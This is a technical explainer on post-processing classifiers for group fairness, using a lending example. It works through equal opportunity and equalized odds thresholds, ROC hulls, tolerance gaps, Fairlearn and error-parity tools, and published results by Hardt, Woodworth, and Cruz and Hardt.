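For equalized odds, the lender can read the solution directly from the overlap of the two parallelograms, which is itself a parallelogram. In this example, each point in the overlap corresponds to exactly one rule, and its corners correspond to the vertices of the feasible set.

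Two of the corners are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third is where the left edge of group 0's parallelogram crosses the top edge of group 1's. On the left edge, the true positive rate is 4.5 times the false positive rate, and on the top edge it is 5/9 plus 4/9 of the false positive rate. Setting the two expressions equal gives a false positive rate of 10/73, about 0.14, and a true positive rate of 45/73, about 0.62. The fourth corner, (63/73, 28/73), is the reflection of the third through (0.5, 0.5).

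With 800 qualified and 700 unqualified people, a rule at a common point (FPR, TPR) makes 800·(1 − TPR) + 700·FPR errors. That is 800 errors at (0, 0), 700 at (1, 1), about 1,097 at the reflected corner and about 402.7 at (10/73, 45/73), which is therefore the optimum.

To reach it, the lender sets p_10 = 50/73, p_00 = 0, p_11 = 1 and p_01 = 3/73. In group 0, it randomly withdraws about 195 of the 620 acceptances. In group 1, it keeps all the acceptances and also accepts about 14 of the 350 people it had refused. Two of the four probabilities are fractional, which is the most that equalized odds allows.

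Both fractional probabilities can also fall in the same group if one group's original point lies inside the other group's parallelogram. The lender can then keep the first group's original decisions and randomise both cells of the second group to bring its rates down to the same point.

In the example, the equalized odds rule makes only about ten more errors than the equal opportunity rule, but its decisions are very different. It accepts 62% of qualified people instead of 90%. It also accepts 14% of unqualified people in each group, while the equal opportunity rule accepts 20% of them in group 0 and 77.5% in group 1.

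### How a small change moves the optimum

Under equal opportunity, the choice between t = 0.6 and t = 0.9 is close. The slope of E between them is only −36.1 because two large effects nearly cancel. Raising t by one unit prevents about 511 errors in group 0 and causes 475 in group 1. If group 1 were larger, with the same rates and the same share of qualified people, the errors caused in group 1 would grow in proportion, while the errors prevented in group 0 would stay the same.

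The two effects balance when group 1 has grown by about 7.6%, from 500 people to 538. At exact balance, the vertices at t = 0.6 and t = 0.9 tie with each other and with every rule on the edge between them. With 8% growth, to 540 people, the slope is about +1.9 and the optimum is at t = 0.6.

| With 540 people in group 1 | Rule at t = 0.9 | Rule at t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 412.7 | 412.1 |
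| Qualified people accepted, in each group | 90% | 60% |
| People accepted in group 0 | 620 | 413 |
| People accepted in group 1 | 445.5 | 162 |

The solver returns the second rule because it makes 0.6 fewer errors among 1,540 people. To achieve this reduction, the lender refuses a random third of the people it had accepted in group 0 and drops the lottery in group 1. The number of loans falls by almost half, from about 1,065 to 575. Nobody in group 1 is better off than under the original classifier, so one objection is that the lender achieves equality only by treating group 0 worse.

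The lowest achievable loss changes gradually as the data change, but the rule that achieves it can change abruptly. A lender that refitted its rule every month could alternate between these two policies while its reported error rate hardly moved. Sampling error could cause the same switch even if the population did not change.

Changing the costs has the same effect. If a wrong acceptance is just 5% worse than a wrong refusal, the optimum is at t = 0.6. With the dollar costs assumed earlier, the rule at 0.6 costs about $154,000 and the rule at 0.9 costs about $243,000, slightly more than the $240,000 the lender would lose by refusing everyone.

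Equalized odds is more stable in this example. The overlap of the parallelograms depends on each group's rates, not its size. The corner at (10/73, 45/73) stays optimal while the ratio of unqualified to qualified people, multiplied by the relative cost of a wrong acceptance, is between 4/9 and 4.5. At equal costs the ratio is now 0.875, and it would stay below 1.5 however large group 1 became. With 540 people in group 1, equalized odds makes about 0.03 more errors than the best equal opportunity rule, so the lender gains almost nothing from the weaker requirement.

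Awasthi and colleagues found a similar stability under equalized odds when the group labels used to fit the rule contain errors. They proved part of their result for a special case in which the four combinations of group and outcome are equally common and every label is equally likely to be wrong. In that case, if fewer than half the labels are wrong, the errors change the fractional probabilities but not which group's original acceptances the optimal rule leaves untouched.

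In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018) deliberately add random noise to the counts before solving a similar program, so that the resulting rule reveals little about any one person's group. They prove that the additional error and unfairness shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of people in the data. With enough data, the noise should therefore do little harm to the rule's overall performance, but near a tie it could still determine which of two very different rules the lender adopts.

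A lender can check for this problem by computing the loss at the neighbouring vertices as well as at the best one. When the losses are nearly equal, it needs another criterion. Jiang and Dobriban, who face a choice among many rules with the same error rates, suggest minimising the number of changed decisions. In the near-tie above, that criterion favours t = 0.6, which changes about 207 decisions, over t = 0.9, which changes about 284. A lender that cares more about reaching qualified people would choose t = 0.9.

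The lender could also add a minimum true positive rate to the program. With a minimum of 0.8 and 540 people in group 1, the best rule keeps eight ninths of the acceptances in group 0 and accepts half of the people originally refused in group 1. It makes about 412.5 errors, and the true positive rate can no longer fall to 0.6 as group 1 grows. This rule randomises in two cells because the minimum is an additional active constraint that replaces a limit on one of the probabilities.

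## What changes when the model gives a score?

A rule that uses only the yes/no prediction cannot distinguish between the 350 people in group 1 whom the classifier refused. A lender that has kept the scores can accept those with the best scores instead of choosing at random.

Suppose the scores in the example take these values:

| Group | Score | Qualified | Unqualified | Original decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
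| 0 | 0.87 | 540 | 80 | accept |
| 0 | 0.16 | 60 | 320 | refuse |
| 1 | 0.8 | 120 | 30 | accept |
| 1 | 0.4 | 60 | 90 | refuse |
| 1 | 0.1 | 20 | 180 | refuse |

Each score equals the share of people with that score who are qualified. A score is calibrated within groups if this holds in every group. The original classifier accepts everyone who scores above 0.5.

If the lender lowers the threshold to 0.3 in group 1 only, it also accepts the 150 people there who score 0.4. It then accepts 180 of the 200 qualified people in group 1, which matches group 0's true positive rate of 0.9. The lender needs no lottery and makes 140 errors in each group, or 280 in total, compared with 392.5 under the best rule based on the yes/no prediction. Group 1's false positive rate falls from 77.5% to 40%, and the share of people accepted in that group who would repay rises from about 44% to 60%.

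### One curve for each group

As the lender lowers a group's threshold, both of the group's rates rise. The group's point moves from (0, 0), where the lender accepts nobody, to (1, 1), where it accepts everybody. This path is the group's ROC curve, short for receiver operating characteristic. For a threshold τ, Hardt and colleagues define the point as

C_a(τ) = (P(R > τ | Y = 0, A = a), P(R > τ | Y = 1, A = a)).

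Group 1's curve in the example has four points: (0, 0), (0.1, 0.6), (0.4, 0.9) and (1, 1). Group 0's has three, because its score takes only two values.

The lender can reach points between these by mixing two thresholds, applying the lower one with probability p and the higher one otherwise. Each of the group's rates is then a weighted average of the rates at the two thresholds, with weights p and 1 − p. The group's point therefore lies on the chord, the straight line between the two points on the curve, and the lender can reach any point on the chord by varying p. The lender always accepts people above the higher threshold, always refuses people below the lower one, and accepts those in between with probability p.

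The points the lender can reach by mixing thresholds form a region D_a, the convex hull of the curve. This region plays the role that the parallelogram played for a yes/no prediction. Hardt and colleagues ignore the part below the diagonal, where a rule does worse than chance.

### Finding the common true positive rate

If both curves are continuous, each group has a threshold for every true positive rate, so the lender can satisfy equal opportunity with one fixed threshold per group. Hardt and colleagues conclude that the optimal rule needs no randomness.

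That conclusion also requires curves without dents. A curve has a dent if people in some range of scores are less likely to be qualified than people with slightly lower scores. The chord across the dent lies above the curve, so choosing randomly between the thresholds at the dent's two ends gives a lower false positive rate than a single threshold between them with the same true positive rate. A calibrated score's curve has no dents because its slope at a threshold r is proportional to r/(1 − r), so the curve only gets flatter as the threshold falls.

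The lender still has to choose the common true positive rate, t. As with the yes/no prediction, the lowest cost of reaching t is a convex function of t, because each further increase in t adds at least as many false positives as the previous increase of the same size.

Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so the lender can find the best t by ternary search. The lender computes the loss at the two values of t that divide the range into thirds, then discards the outer third next to the value with the higher loss. In the example, the lowest number of errors is about 580 at t = 1/3 and 376 at t = 2/3, so the best t can't be below 1/3. Each round keeps two thirds of the range, so twenty rounds narrow it to a width of about 0.0003.

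The search ends at t = 0.9, as it did for the yes/no prediction, but the choice is no longer close. Between 0.6 and 0.9, the number of errors now falls by 411 per unit of t, compared with 36 before. With only the yes/no prediction, the optimum moved to 0.6 if group 1 grew by about 7.6%. With the score, group 1 would have to become more than five times as large. The optimum is also less sensitive to costs, and stays at 0.9 until a wrong acceptance costs about 2.06 times as much as a wrong refusal. The dollar costs assumed earlier have a slightly higher ratio, 2.33, so the rule at 0.6 is still cheaper, at about $154,000 compared with $164,000.

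### A formula for the thresholds

If the score is calibrated, a formula also gives the thresholds. Let c_FP be the cost of a wrong acceptance and c_FN the cost of a wrong refusal. An applicant with score r is qualified with probability r, so accepting costs c_FP·(1 − r) on average and refusing costs c_FN·r. With no fairness condition, the lender should accept when r exceeds c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN). This threshold is 0.5 when the two costs are equal and 0.7 when c_FP is $700 and c_FN is $300.

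Equal opportunity adds the condition TPR_a = t for each group, where the lender is free to choose t. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns each condition into a price, λ_a, for the true positive rate. The lender minimises

expected loss − Σ_a λ_a·(TPR_a − t)

and sets the prices so that the conditions hold.

Accepting an applicant with score r adds r qualified acceptances on average. The true positive rate divides these by the number of qualified people in the group, so the applicant contributes in proportion to r/P(Y = 1, A = a). The lender should therefore accept when

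c_FP·(1 − r) < c_FN·r + λ_a·r/P(Y = 1, A = a),

or equivalently when

r > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN + λ_a/P(Y = 1, A = a)).

The common rate t enters the minimised expression only through the term t·Σλ_a. At the best t, a small change in t must leave the expression unchanged, so the multipliers λ_a sum to zero. With two groups, one multiplier is positive and the other is its negative. The threshold falls in the group with the positive multiplier and rises in the other.

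In the example, qualified people in group 0 make up 0.4 of all applicants and those in group 1 make up 0.133. If false positives and false negatives are weighted equally, λ_1 = 0.2 and λ_0 = −0.2 give thresholds of 1/(2 − 0.5) ≈ 0.67 in group 0 and 1/(2 + 1.5) ≈ 0.29 in group 1. Although λ has the same size in both groups, it moves group 1's threshold further because group 1 has fewer qualified people, so each of them has a larger effect on the group's true positive rate. Any λ_1 between about 0.07 and 0.34 leads to the same decisions, since no one's score lies in the ranges over which the thresholds move.

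Hardt and colleagues didn't give an explicit formula. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2019) derived one for the case where both kinds of error count equally, in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) derived group-specific thresholds from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test with a given rate of false alarms. Finding that test and finding the best fair classifier both involve maximising one linear function while holding another fixed.

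Two papers from 2026 give the same formula in different notation. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, write the threshold as

1 / (2 − (2a − 1)·λ/π_1a),

where π_1a is P(Y = 1, A = a). The factor 2a − 1 is 1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0, which builds in the condition that the multipliers sum to zero. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, multiply the top and bottom by that probability, which they write as p_a1:

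p_a1 / (2p_a1 − (2a − 1)·λ).

Setting both costs to 1, λ_1 to −λ and λ_0 to λ in the general formula gives both expressions. A positive λ therefore makes acceptance harder in group 1, so the example's λ_1 = 0.2 corresponds to λ = −0.2. Sakata and Fukuchi also give the threshold on the log-odds scale, which many models use internally, as −log(1 − (2a − 1)·λ/p_a1).

Their threshold for demographic parity is instead 1/2 + (2a − 1)·λ/(2p_a), where p_a is the group's share of the population. Under parity, every acceptance counts equally towards the constraint, so λ shifts the threshold by a fixed amount. If the shift is large enough, the threshold reaches zero and the lender accepts people who are certain to default. Under equal opportunity, an applicant counts in proportion to r, so the threshold can approach zero but never reach it.

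Sharma and colleagues find λ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval of possible values and keeping the half in which the gap between the true positive rates reaches the permitted level. They need only scores and group labels, because with a calibrated score the lender can estimate the true positive rate without knowing any outcomes. It divides the sum of the scores of the people it accepts by the sum of all scores in the group. In group 1, this gives (150 × 0.8 + 150 × 0.4)/200 = 0.9. Chzhen and colleagues also set the thresholds with unlabelled data, after using labelled data to estimate the score. But if the score is wrong for one group, the estimated rates can match while the real ones differ. Comparing ROC curves computed from recorded outcomes avoids this problem and also works for uncalibrated scores.

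### Why real data bring randomness back

These formulas assume that no noticeable fraction of a group shares a single score. Real samples are finite, so the true positive rate changes in steps. The example avoids a lottery only because its numbers let both groups reach a true positive rate of exactly 0.9. If group 0 had 601 qualified people and group 1 had 199, all with different scores, the possible rates would be multiples of 1/601 and 1/199, which coincide only at 0 and 1.

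The lender then has to accept a small gap or randomise. On a finite sample, there may be no multiplier that closes the gap exactly, so Chzhen and colleagues choose the one that makes it smallest. Zeng and colleagues show that when many people have scores exactly at a threshold, as can happen with discrete features, the optimal rule must randomise among them.

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, break such ties by adding a tiny random number to the model's estimated risks each time it makes a prediction. Chance therefore decides the outcome for people whose scores are exactly at the threshold. They suggest using approximate fairness to avoid this randomness.

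In an example from Fairlearn's documentation, the ThresholdOptimizer tool adjusts a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital, so that women and men have the same true positive rate. For each patient, the resulting rule chooses at random between two thresholds set for that patient's sex.

| | Higher threshold (probability) | Lower threshold (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.110 (0.628) | 0.096 (0.371) |
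| Men | 0.104 (0.997) | 0.099 (0.002) |

A woman who scores above 0.110 always gets a positive prediction, and one who scores below 0.096 never does. A woman who scores in between gets one with a probability of about 0.37.

As with the yes/no prediction, an exact solution would need a lottery for only one sex, because the other would be at a corner of its hull and have a single fixed threshold. But according to Fairlearn's reference page, the tool tries only a grid of values common to both groups, by default about 0.001 apart. A grid value will rarely match a corner's height exactly, so both groups usually end up partway along an edge. The men's result fits this explanation, since their rule uses the threshold of 0.104 almost all the time. A user could fix the men's threshold at 0.104 and recompute the women's mixture to match, which would remove the men's lottery with almost no effect on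 accuracy.

The version of the tool matters more than the grid. Before version 0.7, ThresholdOptimizer used only the output of a model's "predict" function, which for a classifier is normally the yes/no decision. This remained the default until version 0.10, when the tool began to use probabilities by default where the model provides them. A lender like the one in the example could therefore have had scores and still received the rule with 392.5 errors instead of the one with 280.

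### Equalized odds needs a common point

Under equalized odds, the groups' common point must lie inside every group's hull. If the curves cross, the lender can reach the crossing point with a fixed threshold in each group, but that point may be a poor compromise between the two kinds of error. If one curve lies entirely above the other, the only fixed thresholds that satisfy equalized odds accept everyone or refuse everyone.

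The best achievable curve is the lower of the groups' hull boundaries at each false positive rate. In the example, the best common point is (0.4, 0.9), a corner of group 1's hull. Group 1 gets the same decisions as under equal opportunity, so nobody in it gains. Group 0 could have had a false positive rate of 0.2 but must move to 0.4. The lender can achieve this by ignoring the score for a random two sevenths of group 0 and accepting nine tenths of those people by lottery. Group 0's true positive rate stays at 0.9, but the lender accepts 80 more people who will default.

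| Expected errors | From the yes/no prediction | From the score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 392.5 | 280 |
| Equalized odds | 402.7 | 360 |

When the lender had only the yes/no prediction, choosing the stricter criterion added about ten errors. With the score it adds 80, because the lender still has to make worse decisions in group 0, even with better information about group 1.

Hardt and colleagues state that a mixture of two thresholds can always reach the common point. This is true when the curve is continuous, but not when it has only a few points. Group 0's hull is a triangle above the diagonal, and a point inside a triangle is generally a mixture of all three corners. Here the lender would refuse everyone with probability 1/35, keep the original decisions with probability 25/35 and accept everyone with probability 9/35.

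Fairlearn handles such points by sometimes ignoring the score. In its equalized odds example, which compares racial groups in the same hospital data, the tool ignores an Asian patient's score with probability 0.445 and then predicts positive with probability 0.511, so even the lowest-scoring Asian patient has about a 23% chance of a positive prediction, compared with about 5% for the lowest-scoring African American patient. Asian patients are affected most because the model predicts best for them. The documentation warns that this is "leveling down", which makes results worse for the better-off group without improving them for anyone else. It also warns that making a positive prediction regardless of the score is unacceptable in some applications.

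The objective that Hardt and colleagues print for this problem, equation (4.5), also needs a correction. With equal costs, it minimises the false positive rate plus the false negative rate, which is 1 − TPR. This leaves out how many people are qualified and unqualified. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, include those shares:

minimise c_FP·P(Y = 0)·FPR + c_FN·P(Y = 1)·(1 − TPR).

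In the example, the 2016 objective is exactly 0.5 at both (0.4, 0.9) and (1/7, 9/14), another corner of the overlap between the hulls. It therefore ranks them equally, even though (0.4, 0.9) leads to 360 errors and (1/7, 9/14) to about 386. The 2016 objective is correct only if the user has already multiplied each loss by the share of people it applies to.

### Allowing a small gap

Cruz and Hardt also let the groups' rates differ by up to a chosen tolerance, ε. Each group then has its own point, (FPR_a, TPR_a), and the overall rates are weighted averages:

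FPR = Σ_a P(A = a | Y = 0)·FPR_a and TPR = Σ_a P(A = a | Y = 1)·TPR_a.

The program minimises the corrected objective subject to two conditions. Each group's point must lie in its own hull, and for any two groups, neither the false positive rates nor the true positive rates may differ by more than ε. Setting ε to 0 gives strict equalized odds. Because the hull of a finite sample is a polygon, all of these conditions are linear and a standard solver can handle them. Hardt and colleagues had said that the problem with scores was no longer a linear program, because the hull of a smooth curve isn't a polygon.

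Allowing a small gap between the groups can prevent many errors. In the example, allowing a gap of 0.05 under equalized odds reduces the expected errors from 360 to about 314. Under equal opportunity, the same gap prevents only five errors, because group 1's true positive rate falls from 0.9 to 0.85 and little else changes. Zeng and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable error rate is a convex function of the permitted gap. Each further reduction in the gap therefore lowers accuracy by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size.

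Cruz and Hardt illustrate their program with a case in which strict equalized odds requires randomness but a tolerance of 0.05 does not, because each group's rule can then lie on the edge of that group's hull. This works when the curves have many points, because nearly every position on the edge then corresponds to a single threshold. When a score takes few values, a tolerance can have the opposite effect. The equal opportunity rule in the example had no lottery at zero tolerance, but at a tolerance of 0.05, the rule with the fewest errors accepts a random five sixths of the people in group 1 who score 0.4. A lender that wants to avoid lotteries could keep the exact rule, which makes only five more errors.

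Cruz and Hardt released their program as the error-parity package. According to socialfoundations' *Source code for error_parity.threshold_optimizer*, users can also set separate penalties for false positives and false negatives. Fairlearn added a tolerance in version 0.13.0, but not for equalized odds, where requiring exact equality usually reduces performance the most. Its users can choose between objectives such as accuracy and balanced accuracy, but can't set their own error penalties.

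In both packages, the tolerance applies to the rates on the data used to fit the rule. According to socialfoundations' error-parity example *Achieving different fairness constraints on synthetic data*, the realised rates approach the planned ones on large datasets but vary on small ones. A lender that sets a tolerance of 0.05 could therefore find a larger gap among its next few hundred applicants.

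## Can another method do better?

A lender that can retrain its model can build the fairness requirement into training, where the algorithm has access to every feature, instead of correcting the finished model. With that access, training can produce any rule that post-processing can, so with unlimited data and computing power it can't do worse. Tang and Zhang prove this for equalized odds when post-processing starts from a classifier's yes/no output. In their analysis, post-processing is equivalent to training under the fairness condition with extra constraints, which can't improve performance.

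Whether training does strictly better depends on how much of the useful information in the features is still present in the score.

### With a perfect score, no other method does better

The Bayes optimal score is the true probability that a person is qualified, given everything on file about that person, including the group:

r*(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a).

Proposition 5.2 in the paper by Hardt and colleagues concerns a lender whose score minimises expected squared error among all functions of the features and the group. For any loss function and any oblivious criterion, there is a rule derived from this score and the group that meets the criterion, with an expected loss no higher than that of any other predictor that meets it using the same features. Equal opportunity and equalized odds are both oblivious, so the proposition covers them.

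The proof converts any rival rule into a derived one. Let f(x, a) be the probability that the rival accepts a person with features x in group a. Now take all the people in group a who have the same score r. The rival may accept some of them and refuse others, depending on their features. Replace its decisions with a lottery that accepts each of these people with the rival's average probability:

g(r, a) = E[f(X, a) | R = r, A = a].

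The new rule g uses only the score and the group, so it is a derived predictor.

Everyone in this set is qualified with the same probability, r, whatever their other features, so Y is independent of X given the score and the group. The rival therefore can't pick out the qualified people in the set any better than a lottery. On average, both rules accept the same number of qualified people and the same number of unqualified people from the set. Summing over all scores and groups shows that the two rules have the same joint distribution of target, group and decision. They therefore have the same expected loss, and if the rival meets an oblivious criterion, so does g. Applying this argument to the best rival proves the proposition.

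Suppose the scores in the running example are Bayes optimal. In group 1, 150 people have a score of 0.4, and 60 of them are qualified. Another method might accept the 50 who have lived longest at their current address. Because the score already accounts for length of residence, 40% of those 50 are qualified, so the method accepts 20 qualified people and 30 unqualified ones. Accepting a random third of the 150 gives the same numbers on average.

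The proposition doesn't cover a rival that has collected more data. It also doesn't cover a requirement that the rule ignore group membership, because that requirement restricts how the lender decides, not the joint distribution.

Calibration within groups is also not enough to replace Bayes optimality. Suppose the lender's model ignored payment records. Of the 150 people who score 0.4, 75 have clean records and 55 of those are qualified, while only 5 of the other 75 are qualified. The score is still calibrated, since 60 of the 150 are qualified, but it is no longer Bayes optimal. A method that used the records could satisfy equal opportunity with about 228 errors, at a true positive rate of 0.875 in both groups, while the best rule based on the score makes 280 errors.

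### What an imperfect score can cost

No lender has the Bayes optimal score, so Hardt and colleagues also bounded the loss from using an approximation. They measured the quality of the approximation by its conditional Kolmogorov distance from the optimal score:

d_K(R, R′) = max over a and y, and over all thresholds t, of |P(R > t | A = a, Y = y) − P(R′ > t | A = a, Y = y)|.

To compute the distance between two scores, one applies the same threshold to both and compares the true and false positive rates in each group. The distance is the largest difference in any of these rates at any threshold. If it is 0.02, switching from one score to the other at the same threshold never changes any of these rates by more than two percentage points.

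Theorem 5.6 states that an imperfect score R̂ yields a derived predictor Ỹ that satisfies equalized odds and has

E ℓ(Ỹ, Y) ≤ E ℓ(Y*, Y) + 2√2 · d_K(R̂, R*),

where R* is the Bayes optimal score and Y* is the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds. The same bound holds for equal opportunity. The constant 2√2, about 2.83, assumes that no error costs more than 1. For costs in dollars, the lender multiplies the last term by the cost of the more expensive error.

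A short argument proves such a bound with a smaller constant. Let d be the distance, and suppose the best fair rule puts both groups at the point (FPR*, TPR*). If the lender applies the same thresholds to the imperfect score, each group's false positive rate is at most FPR* + d and its true positive rate is at least TPR* − d. The groups may now be at different points, but the lender can worsen a group's rates by deciding some cases by lottery, so it can bring both groups to (FPR* + d, TPR* − d). If that point is below the diagonal, a pure lottery gives both groups a common point that is closer to the optimum. Neither rate has worsened by more than d, so the expected loss has risen by at most d. For equal opportunity, the same steps work with a separate false positive rate for each group.

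The factor 2√2 can therefore be replaced by 1. Hardt and colleagues got the larger factor because they measured straight-line distances between points, while the argument above treats each rate separately. For 1,500 applicants and a distance of 0.02, the published bound allows about 85 extra errors and the tighter one allows 30.

Even the tighter bound can be far from the actual loss. Suppose the scores in the running example are again Bayes optimal, and a coarser score gives everyone in group 1 whom the classifier refused the same value, 80/350 or about 0.23. At a threshold of 0.2, the original score accepts 40% of the unqualified people in group 1 and the coarser one accepts all of them. The distance is 0.6, so the tighter bound allows the error rate to rise by 60 percentage points. The printed bound allows 170, which is no limit. The number of errors actually rises from 280 to 392.5, which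 raises the error rate by 7.5 percentage points.

The distance also depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the ROC curves, and so the best corrected rule, unchanged, but can make the distance large. Most importantly, a lender can't compute the distance, because it doesn't know the Bayes optimal score. The theorem gives a reason to expect good scores to lead to good corrected rules, but a lender can't use it to verify that a particular score will.

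### A classifier that discards everything except the group

Srebro also co-wrote the best-known criticism of the method, *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017). The paper constructs a case in which correction makes an accurate classifier worthless, even though an accurate and fair rule exists.

In their example, half of all people are qualified, and there is one feature, X, besides the group. Both are either 0 or 1. The group matches Y with probability 1 − ε and the feature matches it with probability 1 − 2ε, independently of each other given Y. With ε = 0.05, the group predicts Y correctly 95% of the time and X predicts it correctly 90% of the time. For 2,000 people, the expected numbers are:

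| Group | X | Qualified | Unqualified | True probability of being qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 855 | 5 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0 | 95 | 45 | 0.679 |
| 0 | 1 | 45 | 95 | 0.321 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 855 | 0.006 |

The most accurate classifier accepts everyone whose probability is above one half, which means everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Its output therefore always equals the group label, and it is wrong about 100 people, or 5%.

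A derived predictor can't do anything useful with this output. Everyone in a group has the same original prediction, so the lender can only choose one acceptance probability for each group. That probability is both the group's true positive rate and its false positive rate. Equalized odds requires the two groups to have the same probability, p. The lender wrongly refuses 1,000 × (1 − p) people and wrongly accepts 1,000 × p, so the corrected rule makes 1,000 errors for any p and is wrong half the time.

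Woodworth and colleagues stated their result for equalized odds, but it also holds for equal opportunity. In this example, matching the true positive rates forces the two acceptance probabilities to be the same, which makes the false positive rates match too. The lender therefore has no more freedom under equal opportunity, the weaker criterion, than under equalized odds.

Accepting everyone with X = 1 would have worked much better. It gives a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in each group, so it satisfies both criteria. It misclassifies 200 people, or 10%.

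The failure comes from correcting the yes/no output instead of the probabilities. A lender that had kept the four probabilities could accept exactly the people with X = 1 by setting a threshold of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 0. No method can do better under either criterion in this example, as we would expect from Proposition 5.2. The thresholds look strange when applied to individuals, though, because the lender refuses people in group 1 who have a 68% chance of repaying and accepts people in group 0 who have a 32% chance.

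Some training methods discard the score, just as a yes/no output does. Woodworth and colleagues show that this happens with the hinge loss, which is used to train support vector machines. The best model under that loss outputs only the more likely class, so it gives the same output for 0.68 and 0.99. With ε = 0.05, the corrected model has a hinge loss of 1, while a model based on X would have at most 0.2. The optimality guarantee does extend to models trained with a strictly convex loss, such as squared error, as long as nothing else restricts the model.

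This example is extreme, since 95% of one group is qualified and only 5% of the other. The problem is milder in the running example, where the lender makes 112.5 more errors if it corrects the yes/no predictions instead of the scores.

### Restricted models and a two-step remedy

Keeping the score doesn't help if the model was too simple to produce a good one. Suppose the lender wants a scorecard that staff can apply by hand, so it uses a linear model with only one variable. With ε = 0.05, a model that uses the group gives a score of 0.95 in group 1 and 0.05 in group 0, with an expected squared error of 0.0475. A model that uses X gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1, with an error of 0.09. Training for accuracy therefore selects the group, and the only fair correction is then to give everyone a score of 0.5, which has an error of 0.25.

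This score is calibrated within groups and trained with squared error, but it still doesn't distinguish between people in the same group. For ε above 0.08, Woodworth and colleagues get a similar result when the model may use both variables but their total weight is limited. Many real models have such limits because unrestricted models tend to fit the noise in small datasets.

A lender can check for the extreme form of this failure by drawing each group's ROC curve. If a curve lies on the diagonal, the score doesn't help predict the outcome within that group, and a derived predictor can do no better than choosing among its members at random. Milder losses are harder to detect, because a curve above the diagonal could still be well below a better model's curve.

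Woodworth and colleagues proposed a two-step remedy. The lender first uses half of the data to train the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose true and false positive rates differ between groups by less than a small tolerance. It then uses the other half to apply Hardt and colleagues' correction to that classifier and reduce the remaining gap. In the example, the first step rules out the classifier that uses the group, because its rates differ by 1, and selects X instead.

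The correction adds little error after such a first step. If a classifier's true and false positive rates each differ between groups by at most α, removing the gaps completely adds at most α to the error rate. This is because a derived predictor can give both groups the higher of the two false positive rates and the lower of the two true positive rates, provided the classifier is better than chance. Neither group's rates then worsen by more than α. For the lender in the running example, α is 0.3, so the bound allows the error rate to rise from 17% to 47%. Under equalized odds, it actually rises to 27%. If training had first reduced the gaps to 0.05, the correction could add at most five percentage points.

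The second step is still useful because training alone can leave a larger gap than the one measured on the training data, especially when the model is complex. The correction, however, doesn't need a larger sample when the model is more complex.

Woodworth and colleagues prove that the first step, finding a nearly optimal classifier with nearly equal error rates, takes exponential time in the worst case for linear classifiers, assuming that a certain problem in logic is as hard as computer scientists believe. Practical training methods therefore solve an easier problem and may miss the best fair classifier. This weakens the theoretical advantage of training, because the argument that it can't do worse than post-processing assumes that the algorithm finds the optimum.

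Woodworth and colleagues also looked for a weaker criterion that would be easier to satisfy. They call it equalized correlations:

Cov(R, A) · Var(Y) = Cov(R, Y) · Cov(Y, A).

Equalized correlations allows the score to correlate with the group only as much as their correlations with the target explain. For linear models trained with squared error, it adds a single linear constraint. The best linear model that satisfies it is a fixed combination of the ordinary least-squares score and the group, so the lender can compute it afterwards without the other features. Under this criterion, post-processing does as well as training with the constraint, provided that the original linear model could use all the features. However, equalized correlations generally guarantees much less than equalized odds. The two are equivalent for linear models when the features, group and target are jointly normal,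 but a yes/no target can't be normally distributed.

### Testing the methods on equal terms

These results don't show how far real scores are from Bayes optimal. Cruz and Hardt ran a large experiment to try to settle whether other methods do better in practice. They identified two flaws in earlier comparisons, which had often found post-processing inferior.

One flaw was that the methods started from different models. A new training method may do better only because its underlying model is better than the one post-processing corrects. The other flaw was that post-processing usually had to equalise the error rates exactly, while the other methods left a gap. Even a small gap can make a large difference to accuracy, as it does in the running example.

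The relaxed linear program described earlier solved the second problem by letting post-processing leave the same gap as any rival method. To solve the first, Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing". They took a model trained to be fair, kept its scores, and chose new thresholds for each group to make the decisions as accurate as possible. This shows how accurate decisions based on those scores can be without a fairness constraint on them. Researchers can then compare the unprocessed model directly with an ordinary one, or correct it again to any permitted gap.

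The experiment included 20 combinations of model and fairness method:

| Type | Methods | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | Gradient boosting, random forest, neural network, logistic regression | 4 |
| Changes to the data | Learned fair representations and correlation remover, each with all four models | 8 |
| Changes to the training | Exponentiated gradient with all four models, grid search with three, and FairGBM | 8 |

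In each experiment, Cruz and Hardt trained 50 versions of every combination with randomly chosen settings, which gave 1,000 models. Five of the six datasets came from the 2018 American Community Survey, and each covered between 0.6 and 2.3 million people. The tasks were to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, changes of address and employment. Cruz and Hardt ran each of these tasks once with the four largest racial groups and once with only the two largest. The sixth dataset, from a survey of medical spending, had about 49,000 people and three groups. The 11 experiments produced 11,000 models in total.

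In each setting, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and selected the most accurate one on validation data, without considering fairness. They then post-processed that model to a range of permitted gaps, in steps of 0.01, and compared it on separate test data with all the models as originally trained. At every level of fairness, the post-processed model was at least as accurate as every original model, within 95% confidence intervals.

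Cruz and Hardt's comparison put post-processing at a disadvantage in one respect. They chose the model to be corrected before looking at the test data, while some of the 1,000 competing models were bound to do well on those data by luck. Post-processing one good model was still competitive.

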